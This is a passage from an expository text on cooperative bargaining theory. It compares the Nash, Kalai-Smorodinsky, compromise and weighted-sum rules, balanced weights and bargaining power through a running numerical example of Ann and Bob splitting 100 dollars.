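
Rachmilevitch studied rules that always give each party at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky utilities. For Ann and Bob, this allows any efficient split that gives Ann between 33.33 and 38.20 dollars. Nash's rule is the only such rule that satisfies independence, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies monotonicity.

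A family of rules due to Joel Sobel connects the two. It first rescales each party's utility so that the fallback is 0 and the best case is 1. If X and Y are the rescaled utilities, it then maximises

(½Xᵗ + ½Yᵗ)^(1/t),

where t is at most 1. Lower values of t put more weight on the party that is doing worse.

| t | Ann's dollars | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00 | Largest sum after rescaling (Peitler's rule) |
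| 1/2 | 30.99 | |
| 0, as a limit | 33.33 | Nash |
| −1 | 35.27 | |
| −∞, as a limit | 38.20 | Kalai-Smorodinsky |

Members of the family with t at or below 0 guarantee each party at least half of its largest possible gain, and they always lie between Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Members with t above 0 have neither property.

A rule can satisfy all three shared axioms and still fall outside this range. Micha Perles and Michael Maschler proposed one in which the parties start from their own best cases and move towards each other along the frontier. At every step, the product of Ann's and Bob's changes in utility is the same for both moves. They meet where Ann has 39.69 dollars, more than either main rule gives her.

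Rachmilevitch found another way to describe the two rules, by relating them to rules that depend on the units of utility. One of these is equal losses, also called equal sacrifice, which led to the least arming in the dispute over land. The table shows how many dollars Ann gets under three of these rules when her utility scale changes.

| Ann's scale | Largest sum | Equal gains | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
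| 0 to 50 | 6.25 | 60.96 | 25.00 |
| 0 to 100 | 25.00 | 38.20 | 38.20 |
| 0 to 200 | 100.00 | 17.16 | 53.59 |

In every row, Nash's 33.33 dollars lies between the largest-sum and equal-gains shares, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 38.20 lies between the equal-gains and equal-losses shares, or equals both. For two parties, Nash's rule is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule that always lies between the largest sum and equal gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule that always lies between equal gains and equal losses or equals both. Nash's rule can therefore be read as a compromise between total benefit and equality, which fits the fact that in suitable units the largest-sum and equal-gains points coincide at the Nash point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a compromise between two kinds of equality. With three or more parties, no scale-invariant rule always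 gives everyone at least the smaller of their largest-sum and equal-gains utilities.

Other rules are possible without scale invariance. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) derives one from five widely accepted axioms, including a guarantee that each of two parties gets at least half of its best case. The rule gives each party that half and then divides the remaining gains equally. Under this rule Ann gets 38.20 dollars, but she would get 42.43 dollars if her utilities were halved.

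### The point nearest the ideal

In the literature on group decisions, "compromise solution" has an older and more specific meaning: the feasible point closest to the ideal point. P. L. Yu introduced the idea in 1973 in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*. Each party's regret is the difference between its best case and what it gets. With a parameter p of at least 1, the rule minimises

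((100 − x)ᵖ + (100 − y)ᵖ)^(1/p)

for Ann and Bob. When p = 1, this is the total regret, and minimising it gives the largest-sum point, with 25 dollars for Ann. When p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance on the graph, and Ann gets 34.78 dollars. As p grows without limit, only the larger regret counts, so the rule equalises the two and Ann gets 38.20. *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, a 1976 follow-up, describes the parameter in the same way: a small p emphasises the group's total, and a larger p gives more weight to individual regrets. The straight-line version has its own axioms, which Voorneveld and van den Nouweland set out in *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*.

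Kıbrıs notes that Yu's rules satisfy individual monotonicity but violate independence and scale invariance. Halving Ann's utilities, for example, reduces her share under the straight-line version from 34.78 to 17.44 dollars. Measuring each regret as a fraction of the party's largest possible gain removes the dependence on units. With that change, p = 1 gives Peitler's rule, and the limit of large p gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The name "the compromise solution" therefore doesn't identify a single rule unless the distance and the scaling of the utilities are also given.

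### Which features favour which rule

The choice depends first on whether the parties' utilities are in comparable units. If they are, as with lives saved or hours of work, scale invariance discards information about how the parties' gains compare. A group that cares most about equality can then choose equal gains, and one that cares most about the total can choose the largest sum. If the parties can also pay each other in money that both value at face value, they can maximise the total and split the surplus over the fallback equally.

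If the units are arbitrary, the number of parties matters next. With three or more, Nash's rule is safer, particularly if some may leave or reopen the deal. With this many parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can leave possible gains unused, and Imai's version has other problems.

For two parties, the choice depends on how well they know their best cases. A firm and a union that both accept a maximum affordable wage can reasonably use the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The rule also suits parties who judge a deal by how close each came to what it could have had. If the best cases are speculative, or one side can change them by lobbying for a cap, Nash's rule avoids arguments about them.

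Nash's rule is also the better default for predicting what two patient bargainers will agree to when they exchange offers, because models of that process support the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule much less. An arbitrator who depends on the parties to reveal new options has more reason to use the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, at least when those options leave the other side's best case unchanged. If the frontier is nearly straight, the two rules give such similar answers that the time is better spent checking the fallback.

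## Finding the weights that balance an outcome

Groups often settle disagreements by giving each member a weight, adding up the weighted utilities for each option, and choosing the option with the largest total. Only the ratio between Ann's and Bob's weights affects the result, so we can set Bob's weight at 1 and call Ann's w. The weighted sum wx + y is largest where giving Ann one more unit of utility reduces Bob's by w units. On their frontier that reduction is x/50, so x = 50w, and Ann gets 25w² dollars, up to the full 100.

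| Ann's weight | Ann's dollars | Same deal as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.25 | |
| 1 | 25.00 | Largest sum |
| 1.155 | 33.33 | Nash |
| 1.236 | 38.20 | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| 1.414 | 50.00 | Equal money |
| 2 or more | 100.00 | Ann takes everything |

Choosing weights is the same as choosing a deal. Every point on the frontier of a convex feasible set maximises some weighted sum, because a straight line can touch the set there without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights. Someone who wants a particular deal can work backwards to weights that make it optimal.

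Where the frontier is straight, weights may also not determine a single deal. In the choice between four offices, any weight for Ann between 2/3 and 5/3 leads to the station. At exactly 2/3, the station, the suburb and every lottery between them have the same weighted total. The Kalai-Smorodinsky point is one of those lotteries, so no weights lead to it alone.

### Why use a weighted sum

A theorem that goes back to John Harsanyi gives a reason for adding up weighted utilities. Suppose someone ranks all outcomes, including lotteries, on behalf of a group. If the ranking follows expected utility theory and puts one outcome at least as high as another whenever every member does, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

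Treutlein adds a reason for everyone to use the same weights when they act separately. In an example adapted from that work, Carol has 10 units of a resource and Dan has 5, and each can spend units on either person's aims. Carol's utility is the number of units spent on her aims. Dan gets √(2b) from each person who spends b units on his aims, so returns diminish separately for each person's spending.

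If Carol spends 0.5 units on Dan's aims and Dan spends 4.5 units on them, Carol has a utility of 10 and Dan has 4. If each spends 2.5 units on Dan's aims, Carol still has 10 but Dan has 4.47. The first plan wastes resources because Carol acts as if one unit of her utility were worth one unit of Dan's, while Dan acts as if it were worth a third of a unit of his. On smooth frontiers, any such difference in weights means that both could have done better.

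### Fixing the weights by a formula

People can choose weights without arguing about the deal by rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended this method in 2020. They treated utility functions as votes and showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, equal variances give every voter the same chance of changing the result.

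Treutlein rejects using the method for bargaining because it can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. In Treutlein's example, two players each have a default action and an alternative.

| Who takes the alternative | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both | −4 | 2 | −2 |

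Player 1's average utility is −2 and player 2's is 1. The squared distances from these averages add up to 10 for each player, so the variances are equal and the utilities get equal weights. The outcome with the largest sum is then (−1, 3). Player 1 would refuse it, because both players get 0 without an agreement. No outcome in this example is better for both than having no agreement, so a bargaining rule should leave them both at 0. But a player can also be offered less than they would get without an agreement when both could gain, as when the largest-sum rule offered Bob less than his income of 80 dollars.

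The variance also depends on which options we include. If we count all splits of the 100 dollars as equally likely, equalising the variances gives Ann a weight of 1.22 and 37.50 dollars. If we count only the splits that give her 50 dollars or less, her weight falls to 0.87 and she gets 18.75 dollars. Her share halves even though the split that gives her 37.50 dollars is still available and neither calculation would have chosen any of the excluded options.

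Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, set the scales differently, to take account of power. Armstrong gives each party a utility of 0 at the fallback and 1 if it had complete control over the other's decisions, then maximises the sum. In the example, a slug that owns perhaps one leaf meets a republic that spans a galaxy. Methods that ignore what each side brings, such as equalising variances, would devote a sizeable part of the galaxy's production to the slug. The republic could gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, while the slug could gain a galaxy from controlling the republic. Armstrong's rule scales both gains to 1, so a leaf for the republic counts as much as a galaxy for the slug, and the republic's wishes dominate the sum.

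Armstrong's rule allows deals in which one party loses, and it selects (1/2, −1/4) if that gives the best available sum. Readers of the post soon found worse cases. Suppose Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values his first unit as much as Alice does, each further unit a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units not at all. Bob can gain at most 0.1, so the rule multiplies his utility by 10. Each unit beyond his first, up to 1.9, then counts for 10/9 if he gets it and 1 if Alice does, so Bob ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1.

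If two people both value the resource evenly, whoever owns slightly more gets everything. One reader used this to show that Alice might refuse a gift to both of them, because the gift would make the other person slightly richer than her, and she would then lose everything she had.

Armstrong's defence is that people should judge a rule before they know whom they will meet. If Alice is equally likely to be on either side of (1/2, −1/4), she gains 1/8 on average, while a rule that forbids such deals would give her nothing. But a reader pointed out that people usually know roughly where they stand. If Alice has an even chance of meeting someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing, she is as likely to lose everything as to gain very little. Armstrong replied that the defence assumes maximum ignorance about whom she might meet. That assumption is hard to justify in an actual negotiation,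 where the parties already know each other.

*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2009) restricts the choice to deals that leave nobody below the fallback. This prevents losses, but it can still leave one party with no gain, as happens to Bob when his income is 80 dollars.

### Weights that pass two tests at once

The formulas above fix the weights first, and the weights then determine the deal. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, instead made the weights depend on the deal. On this view, an outcome is acceptable only if some set of weights makes it both efficient, meaning it has the largest weighted sum, and equitable, meaning all parties have the same weighted gain. Yaari (1981), in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, identified these requirements with the utilitarian and egalitarian theories of justice, respectively.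 Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, traces the underlying result to Harsanyi in 1959 as well as to Shapley.

Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. For each of four deals between Ann and Bob, the table shows the weight for Ann that gives that deal a larger weighted sum than any other, and the weight that makes the weighted gains equal.

| Ann's dollars | Weight for the largest sum (x/50) | Weight for equal gains (y/x) |
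|---|---|---|
| 25.00 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 33.33 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 38.20 | 1.236 | 1.000 |
| 50.00 | 1.414 | 0.707 |

As Ann's share grows, the weight in the middle column rises and the weight in the last column falls, so they are equal at only one point, the Nash point. With a weight of 1.1547 for Ann and 1 for Bob, her weighted gain there is 1.1547 × 57.74 = 66.67, equal to Bob's. The sum of the two, 133.33, is the highest of any feasible deal.

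The columns move in opposite directions because a high weight brings Ann more money when the group maximises a weighted sum and less when it equalises weighted gains. In the second case, a high weight makes her weighted gain large even when her actual gain is small.

In general, if a deal has both the largest weighted sum of gains and equal weighted gains under the same positive weights, and everyone gains something, it is the Nash point. The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the product of n nonnegative numbers is never more than their average raised to the power n. For example, 60 and 80 have an average of 70, and their product, 4,800, is less than 70 × 70 = 4,900.

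Let g₁, …, gₙ be the gains at the balanced deal, λ₁, …, λₙ the weights, and c the weighted gain that all the parties share. Take any other feasible deal that leaves nobody below the fallback, with gains h₁, …, hₙ. The balanced deal has the largest weighted sum, nc, so the average of the numbers λᵢhᵢ is at most c. By the inequality,

(λ₁h₁)(λ₂h₂)⋯(λₙhₙ) ≤ cⁿ = (λ₁g₁)(λ₂g₂)⋯(λₙgₙ).

The same weights appear on both sides, so we can cancel them:

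h₁h₂⋯hₙ ≤ g₁g₂⋯gₙ.

No deal has a larger product of gains than the balanced one, so it is the Nash point.

The converse also holds. If each party's weight is 1/gᵢ at the Nash point, every weighted gain is 1 and the total is n. When the parties move from the Nash point to any other feasible deal, with gains hᵢ, the percentage changes in their gains add up to zero or less, so the ratios hᵢ/gᵢ add up to at most n. The Nash point therefore has the largest weighted sum. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which deal has the largest sum, so Ann and Bob can have weights of 1.1547 and 1 instead of 1/57.74 and 1/66.67. If the parties have unequal bargaining power, the same argument works with weighted gains in proportion to their power.

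Balanced weights adjust for the arbitrary utility units that make the largest-sum and equal-gains rules unreliable. If Ann's utilities were half as large, her balanced weight would double to 2.309 and the deal would stay the same. The weights also adjust for the fallback. If Bob has an income of 40 dollars while they bargain, Ann's utility at the Nash solution is 44.72 and Bob's gain is 40. Her weight is then 0.894, and both weighted gains are 40.

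The weights also explain why Bill, in his barter with Jack, gives up a ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. Bill gains 12 from the whole trade and Jack gains 5, so a unit of Bill's utility has 5/12 of the weight of a unit of Jack's. Bill's value for the ball then counts as 0.83, less than Jack's 1, so the ball goes to Jack. Jack's knife, worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, counts as 2.5 for Bill, so it goes to Bill. Giving each object to the person with the higher weighted value for it reproduces the whole trade.

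### Searching for the weights

A group that can maximise the product of the gains, or the sum of their logarithms, doesn't need to search for the weights, because each is the inverse of the corresponding gain. A search is useful when the group can only maximise weighted sums, for example because its planning software adds up scores.

The obvious way to search for the balancing weight fails here because each step moves the weight in the right direction but too far. The method is to guess a weight for Ann, find the deal with the largest weighted sum, reset her weight to y/x so that the weighted gains at that deal are equal, and repeat. Starting from a weight of 1, the best deal is (50, 75), so the new weight is 1.5. The best deal is then (75, 43.75), so the next weight is 0.58. The weight after that is 3.14, at which Ann gets all the money and Bob's gain is 0, and the search breaks down. Near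 the answer, the error roughly doubles at each step and changes sign.

Moving only halfway to the new weight fixes this. The weights are then 1, 1.25, 1.11, 1.18 and 1.14, and the error roughly halves at each step. But half-steps can still fail when the frontier is nearly straight, because a small change in the weights then moves the best deal a long way. If Ann's utility is proportional to mʳ, a full step multiplies the error by about 2r/(1 − r), which is 2 for the square root. For r = 0.9, where Ann is close to risk-neutral and the frontier is nearly straight, it is 18, and even a half-step makes the error about 8 times larger.

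Matveenko studied the same search in the reverse order in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*. This version starts from the weights, finds the frontier point where the weighted gains are equal, and then resets the weights to the frontier's slope there. For Ann and Bob, it gives the sequence 1, 1.24, 1.12, 1.17, 1.14, which settles without half-steps.

The reverse order works well on flat frontiers and badly on strongly bent ones. In Matveenko's example, the frontiers have the form axᵖ + byᵖ = c, where a and b are positive constants and c is fixed, and the search converges if p is below 2. On a quarter circle, where p is 2, a search that starts at a weight of 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 0.67 forever.

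Bisection avoids these problems for two parties. Raising Ann's weight raises her utility and lowers Bob's at the deal with the largest weighted sum. If her weighted gain at that deal is larger than his, her weight is too high, and if it is smaller, her weight is too low. We start with a range from 0 to 2 for Ann's weight.

| Ann's weight | Her weighted gain | Bob's gain | Her weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
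| 1 | 50.00 | 75.00 | Too low |
| 1.5 | 112.50 | 43.75 | Too high |
| 1.25 | 78.13 | 60.94 | Too high |
| 1.125 | 63.28 | 68.36 | Too low |
| 1.1875 | 70.51 | 64.75 | Too high |

Five tests put the weight between 1.125 and 1.1875.

With a short list of options, the best deal jumps from one option to another as the weight changes, and the weight that balances the gains can be exactly where the jump happens. In the office problem where Bob would rather work from home than accept a bad deal, his fallback is 20. A weight for Ann just above 2/3 selects the station, where her weighted gain is about 47 and Bob's is 40. A weight just below 2/3 selects the suburb, where hers is about 7 and his is 80. Bisection therefore closes in on 2/3 without finding a balance on either side. At exactly 2/3 the two options tie, so any lottery between them is equally good. An 11/12 chance of the station and a 1/12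 chance of the suburb gives both parties a weighted gain of 43.33, and this lottery is the Nash point.

Bisection finds one number at a time, but a group of three or more has several weights to find at once. Maximizing the sum of logarithms is then much easier.

### Weights as exchange rates

Shapley read the weights as rates at which the parties could exchange utility, much like the rates between currencies. Suppose Ann and Bob are at the largest-sum point, (50, 75), where giving Ann one more unit takes one from Bob. If they could keep trading at that rate, it would be fair to split the total of 125 equally, with Bob giving Ann 12.5 units so that each had 62.5. But the rate holds only very near the starting point, and giving both of them 62.5 would take 101.56 dollars when they have only 100.

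At the Nash point, Bob gives up utility at a rate of 1.1547 units per unit Ann gains. Converted to his units at that rate, their utilities total 133.33, so an equal share is 66.67. Each already has that amount, so no transfer is needed. Such transfers are imaginary, and the Nash point is the only point where the parties have no reason to want one.

Rachmilevitch considers what happens if the parties can actually transfer utility after the deal, but some of it is lost in the transfer. They want to end up with equal utilities that are as high as possible. If nothing is lost, they should choose the largest-sum point and then transfer utility until they are equal. If transfers are impossible, they should choose the equal-gains point. In between, the best starting deal lies between those two points, and every point between them is best for some rate of loss. If Bob must give up 1.1547 units for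 each unit that reaches Ann, the best starting deal is the Nash point. He then gives up enough to raise her utility by 4.1, and both end with 61.88, slightly more than the 61.80 each would get at the equal-gains point. Rachmilevitch acknowledges that this model gives a range of reasonable deals without favouring the Nash point within it.

Philosophers use the two requirements for a different purpose. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who sympathises with everyone and chooses the largest sum. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it, and Rachmilevitch links the equal-gains rule to that thought experiment. The two approaches usually lead to different deals for Ann and Bob, but with balanced weights they lead to the same one.

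### Three or more parties

The theorem holds for any number of parties when the egalitarian requirement is that all weighted gains be equal. Many writers instead require that the smallest weighted gain be as large as possible. This weaker requirement also leads to the Nash point for two parties, but with three parties almost any outcome can satisfy it.

Suppose Carol gains 10 if Ann and Bob reach any agreement, however they split the 100 dollars. With a weight of 0.1, her weighted gain is 1. If Ann's weight is 1.414 and Bob's is 1, the equal split of the money has the largest weighted sum. The smallest weighted gain is Carol's, and no other split can raise it, so the equal split passes both tests. Almost any other split would also pass with suitable weights, because the second test looks only at the smallest weighted gain, which is Carol's even when Ann's and Bob's are unequal.

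Requiring all three weighted gains to be equal restores the single answer. Carol's weight has to rise until her weighted gain matches the others, and Ann's and Bob's weighted gains match only at their Nash point. In this example, it would also work to set Carol aside once she can gain no more and then raise the smaller of the remaining weighted gains, as Imai's version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does. Matveenko treats the two wordings as equivalent, which is correct in that setting because every party's gain trades off against the others'.

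A frontier with corners doesn't cause the same trouble. Any weight between 1/3 and 1/2 for Bill gives his barter with Jack the largest weighted sum, but only 5/12 also equalises the weighted gains. Shapley, however, intended the principle for games in which subgroups can also act on their own. In those games, more than one outcome can satisfy it, because the exchange rates also affect how much each subgroup could get alone.

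### Do balanced weights show that a deal is fair?

In this theorem, a larger weight means only that the person's gain is a smaller number. When Alice and Bob could divide their tokens but not pay each other, the Nash point gave each of them half, although a token was worth one cent to her and 10 million dollars to him. If we measure their utilities in dollars, balance requires Alice's weight to be a billion times Bob's. That ratio comes from the slope of the frontier, not from a judgement that Alice matters more.

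Treutlein uses a similar point against Armstrong. Since every efficient deal maximises some weighted sum, maximising one is no reason to prefer a rule. The balance theorem also requires equal gains, but it measures them in units chosen to make them equal. This requirement can persuade someone who already thinks the original units mean nothing, but an arbitrator who thinks they are meaningful, as when they count lives saved, has no reason to rescale them.

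*Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* observes that a competitive market can be seen as maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that follow "one dollar one vote". The paper's alternative weights come from perception. The smallest change a person notices serves as a unit for comparing people, and each person's weight is the inverse of this unit. If Ann just notices a change of 1 on her scale and Bob just notices a change of 1.25 on his, her weight is 1.25 times his, and she gets 39.06 dollars. Such weights would carry information about the people themselves, but someone would have to measure them and persuade the parties that noticing finer differences should earn a larger share.

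Matveenko suggests that weights come from public opinion. Each party tries to make its own gains look modest and the other's look excessive, because a society that equalises weighted gains gives more to a party with a lower weight. Neither side can win this contest outright. If they are equally strong, a 1 percent cut in Ann's weight comes with a 1 percent rise in Bob's, so the product of the two weights stays fixed, say at 1. An arbitrator can use any pair of weights with this product, and chooses the pair and the deal that make the smaller weighted gain as large as possible. For any given deal, the best pair makes both weighted gains equal to √(xy). This is largest at the Nash point, where it equals 62.04, so the arbitrator chooses that deal. This explains how an even contest might produce weights, but it doesn't show that the contest was fair.

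Once the parties have agreed on the overall balance, they can leave many small decisions to people who all apply the same balanced weights, and those decisions will be efficient. But the parties have to recalculate the weights when circumstances change. Suppose Ann and Bob fix her weight at 1.1547 and the pot then grows from 100 dollars to 200. Maximising the weighted sum still gives her 33.33 dollars, and Bob gets the whole increase. Nash's rule would give her 66.67 dollars, with a new weight of 1.633.

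### Does the Nash point lean towards the sum or towards equality?

For two parties, the Nash point always lies between the largest-sum and equal-gains points. Rachmilevitch gives several reasons to think that it is nearer to the largest-sum point. If the Nash point gives equal gains, it must also have the largest sum, because the balanced weights are then equal. At a corner, however, the Nash point can have the largest sum without giving equal gains. For example, the station office, at (70, 60), is both the Nash point and the largest-sum point, but equal gains would require a lottery that gives each person 64.

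Rachmilevitch also compares the Nash point with a mixed rule that maximises half the sum of the utilities plus half the smaller one, after scaling each party's best case to 1. The Nash point always lies between this rule's choice and the largest-sum point. This result is not very informative for Ann and Bob, however. The mixed rule moves away from equal gains only if one party could gain more than two units for each unit the other loses. At Ann and Bob's equal-gains point, that gain is only 1.24 units, so the mixed rule picks equal gains.

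Changing the mixture is more informative. We can find how much weight must go on the sum, with the rest on the smaller utility, for the mixture to select the Nash point. Rachmilevitch reports that on the rescaled utilities, this weight is always at least half. For Ann and Bob it is 87 percent.

In 2023, Rachmilevitch reached a more even-handed conclusion with a different measure. Two people divide a pie of size 1, and the midpoint between the largest sum and equal gains is the division where utility minus marginal utility is the same for both. At the Nash point, the ratio of marginal utility to utility is the same for both. If this ratio is below 1, the Nash point is on the largest-sum side of the midpoint and counts as closer to the largest sum. If it is above 1, the Nash point counts as closer to equal gains.

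This measure subtracts marginal utility from utility, and marginal utility is utility per unit of pie, so the result depends on the unit we choose. If we count the whole 100 dollars as one unit, with utilities from 0 to 1, Ann and Bob's ratio is 1.5 and the Nash point leans towards equality. If we count in single dollars, with utilities from 0 to 100, the ratio is 0.015 and the same deal leans towards the sum. Ann's share at the midpoint moves from 31.95 dollars to about 38.09, crossing her Nash share. The 2014 comparison avoids this problem because it uses only the utilities, each as a fraction of the person's best case.

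Rachmilevitch (2019) also proposes, in *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*, that if a rule lowers either the total utility or the smallest utility when new options become available, it must raise the other. For two parties, Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies this condition and other standard axioms. This supports a compromise between raising the total and raising the smallest utility, but doesn't show which of them the compromise favors.

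The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule breaks the condition when a cap of 75 dollars on Ann's share is lifted. The rule gives her 33.33 dollars with the cap and 38.20 without it. In balanced units, where Ann's utilities are multiplied by 1.1547, lifting the cap reduces the total utility from 133.33 to 133.17 and the smaller utility from 66.67 to 61.80, so having more options makes the outcome worse by both standards. Nash's rule gives Ann 33.33 dollars in both cases.

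None of this extends to three or more parties. The 2019 condition then contradicts the other axioms, and a person's utility under Nash's rule need not lie between their utilities under the largest sum and equal gains. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol divide 100 dollars, and each dollar is worth 3 to Ann, 2 to Bob and 1 to Carol. The largest sum gives Ann everything, and equal gains gives each of them a utility of 54.55. Nash's rule gives each of them a third of the money, so Bob's utility is 66.67, higher than under either other rule. He gets nothing under the largest sum because Ann values each dollar more, and equal gains limits his share because Carol needs more money to reach the same utility.

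## Allowing for unequal bargaining power

Nash's symmetry axiom treats the bargainers as equally strong, which they often are not. The fallbacks and the feasible set already reflect many inequalities. If Ann has an income while the talks last, her fallback is higher, and if a fund may not pay Bob more than 70 dollars, the feasible set is smaller. But Ann may also be more patient than Bob, or represent more people, and neither difference changes the utility of any split. Economists usually allow for such differences by giving each party an exponent, which they call its bargaining power.

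### The weighted Nash product

If Ann has bargaining power α, between 0 and 1, Bob has the remaining 1 − α. With a fallback of (a, b), the weighted Nash rule picks the feasible point that maximises

(x − a)^α (y − b)^(1 − α).

When α is 1/2, this is the square root of the ordinary product, so the rule picks the Nash point.

For Ann and Bob, with a fallback of (0, 0), a small increase in x raises the logarithm of the first factor at the rate α/x. It lowers the logarithm of the second at the rate (1 − α)(x/50)/(100 − x²/100). The product peaks where the two rates are equal, which gives

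x = 100√(α/(2 − α)).

Ann therefore gets 100α/(2 − α) dollars. With a bargaining power of 0.2 she gets 11.11 dollars, which gives her a utility of 33.33 and Bob a utility of 88.89. With a power of 2/3 she gets 50 dollars, and with 0.8 she gets 66.67.

A power of 0.2 brings Ann less than 20 dollars because her caution still counts against her. If she valued money at face value, she would get exactly 20. For that case, Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, gives the general formula

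Ann's share = a + α(100 − a − b).

Adding a dollar to Ann's fallback raises her share by 1 − α dollars, and taking a dollar from Bob's raises it by α dollars. With equal power, each change brings her 50 cents. If α is 0.8, improving her own fallback by a dollar brings her 20 cents, while worsening Bob's brings her 80. The stronger party therefore gains more by threatening to worsen the other's fallback than by improving its own.

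The tests for the Nash point need only small changes. As Matveenko shows, the agreement now divides the tangent in proportion to the powers instead of halving it. At (33.33, 88.89) the tangent meets the axes at 166.67 for Ann and 111.11 for Bob, and the agreement gives her 20 percent of her intercept and him 80 percent of his. In the percentage test, each person's percentage change is now multiplied by their power. Moving to an equal split of the money would raise Ann's gain by 112 percent and cut Bob's by 44 percent. Multiplied by 0.2 and 0.8, these changes become +22 and −35, which add up to a negative number, so the move fails the test.

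The balanced-weight method also extends to unequal power, but the weighted gains must then be in the ratio of the powers rather than equal. The point (33.33, 88.89) has the largest weighted sum when Ann's weight is 33.33/50, or 0.667. Her weighted gain is then 22.22 and Bob's is 88.89, a ratio of 1 to 4. The proof for equal power still works if its average weights each party by its power. With many parties, a computer can again maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains, with each logarithm now multiplied by that party's power.

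### What remains without symmetry

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the weighted rules in 1972. Kalai (1977) proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that they are exactly the rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry.

The outcome in one problem is enough to determine the whole rule. Suppose both people value money at face value, so that the frontier is a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 0). Efficiency puts the agreement on this line, but without symmetry the axioms don't determine where. Say the rule gives Ann 20. In any other problem, we can rescale the utilities so that the weighted Nash point, with a power of 0.2 for Ann, becomes (20, 80). By the same reasoning as in Nash's proof, the whole feasible set then lies on or below the straight line. This set is the first problem's feasible set with some options removed, and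 (20, 80) is still available, so by independence the agreement stays there.

An arbitrator who accepts the other axioms can therefore set the exponents by asking how two risk-neutral people in the parties' positions should divide 100 dollars. The axioms allow any split, even one that gives Bob everything. Treutlein reports a version of the theorem that excludes this extreme by replacing efficiency with a requirement that everyone gain something.

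*Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) derives the weighted Nash solution from only two axioms. These are independence and the requirement that nobody do worse than in a lottery that picks one party to dictate the deal, where Ann's chance of being picked equals her bargaining power. If that chance is 0.2, the lottery is worth 20 to Ann and 80 to Bob, and the weighted Nash point gives them 33.33 and 88.89.

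The rule always passes this test because Ann's best case can't lie beyond the point where the tangent meets her axis. The agreement gives her 20 percent of the distance to that point, so it gives her at least 20 percent of her best case. To see that no other rule works, consider the larger problem formed by the triangle between the tangent and the two axes. The lottery over dictators in that problem is worth exactly (33.33, 88.89), which lies on its frontier, so any rule that passes the test must pick that point. By independence, the rule must still pick it when the extra options are removed.

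### Power from patience

The axioms don't determine the exponent. The best-known way to derive it is from a model in which the parties take turns making offers. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one after a delay. The number of rounds is unlimited, and nobody can commit to a final offer. The only pressure to agree comes from the parties' discount rates.

Suppose Ann discounts at 5 percent a month and Bob at 10 percent, both value money at face value, and offers come a month apart. Waiting a month then multiplies the value of a payment by 0.951 for Ann and by 0.905 for Bob. In equilibrium each proposer offers the other exactly what the other could get by refusing and making the next proposal. If Ann keeps u when she proposes and Bob keeps v when he does, then

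100 − u = 0.905v and 100 − v = 0.951u.

The solution is u = 68.32 and v = 35.01. Ann gets 68.32 dollars if she makes the first offer and 64.99 if Bob does, and the other player accepts at once in both cases. With daily offers, Ann gets 66.72 and 66.61 dollars respectively. As the delay between offers shrinks further, her share approaches Bob's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates, which is 10/15, or two thirds.

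Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that there is no other equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues give a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let L be the least that Ann gets in any equilibrium when she proposes, and M the most that Bob gets when he proposes. Bob will accept anything above 0.905M, since he can't do better by refusing, so L is at least 100 − 0.905M. Ann can refuse Bob's offer and get at least L a month later, so M is at most 100 − 0.951L. Together, these bounds imply that L is at least 68.32. The same argument with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that Ann can't get more than 68.32.

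If Ann instead has her usual utility of 10√m, the same reasoning applies to utilities. With monthly offers she gets 52.50 dollars if she starts and 47.50 if Bob does. As the delay shrinks, both figures approach 50, the weighted Nash point with a power of 2/3 for Ann. Moving from Ann's proposal to Bob's multiplies her utility by 0.951 and divides his by 0.905. Raised to the powers 2/3 and 1/3, both factors become 0.967 and cancel, so the two proposals have the same weighted product. They lie on opposite sides of the point where that product is largest, and they approach it as the delay shrinks.

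The even split has a simpler explanation: Ann and Bob have the same preferences over delayed payments. Ann values a payment m at √m and discounts at 5 percent, while Bob values money at face value and discounts at 10 percent. Squaring Ann's discounted utilities gives Bob's, and squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. The model contains no gambles, so a different choice of utility scale moves the inequality from the exponent to the curvature of the utility function. An arbitrator who measures Ann's utility with gambles and then takes her exponent from her discount rate is combining two scales that may not match.

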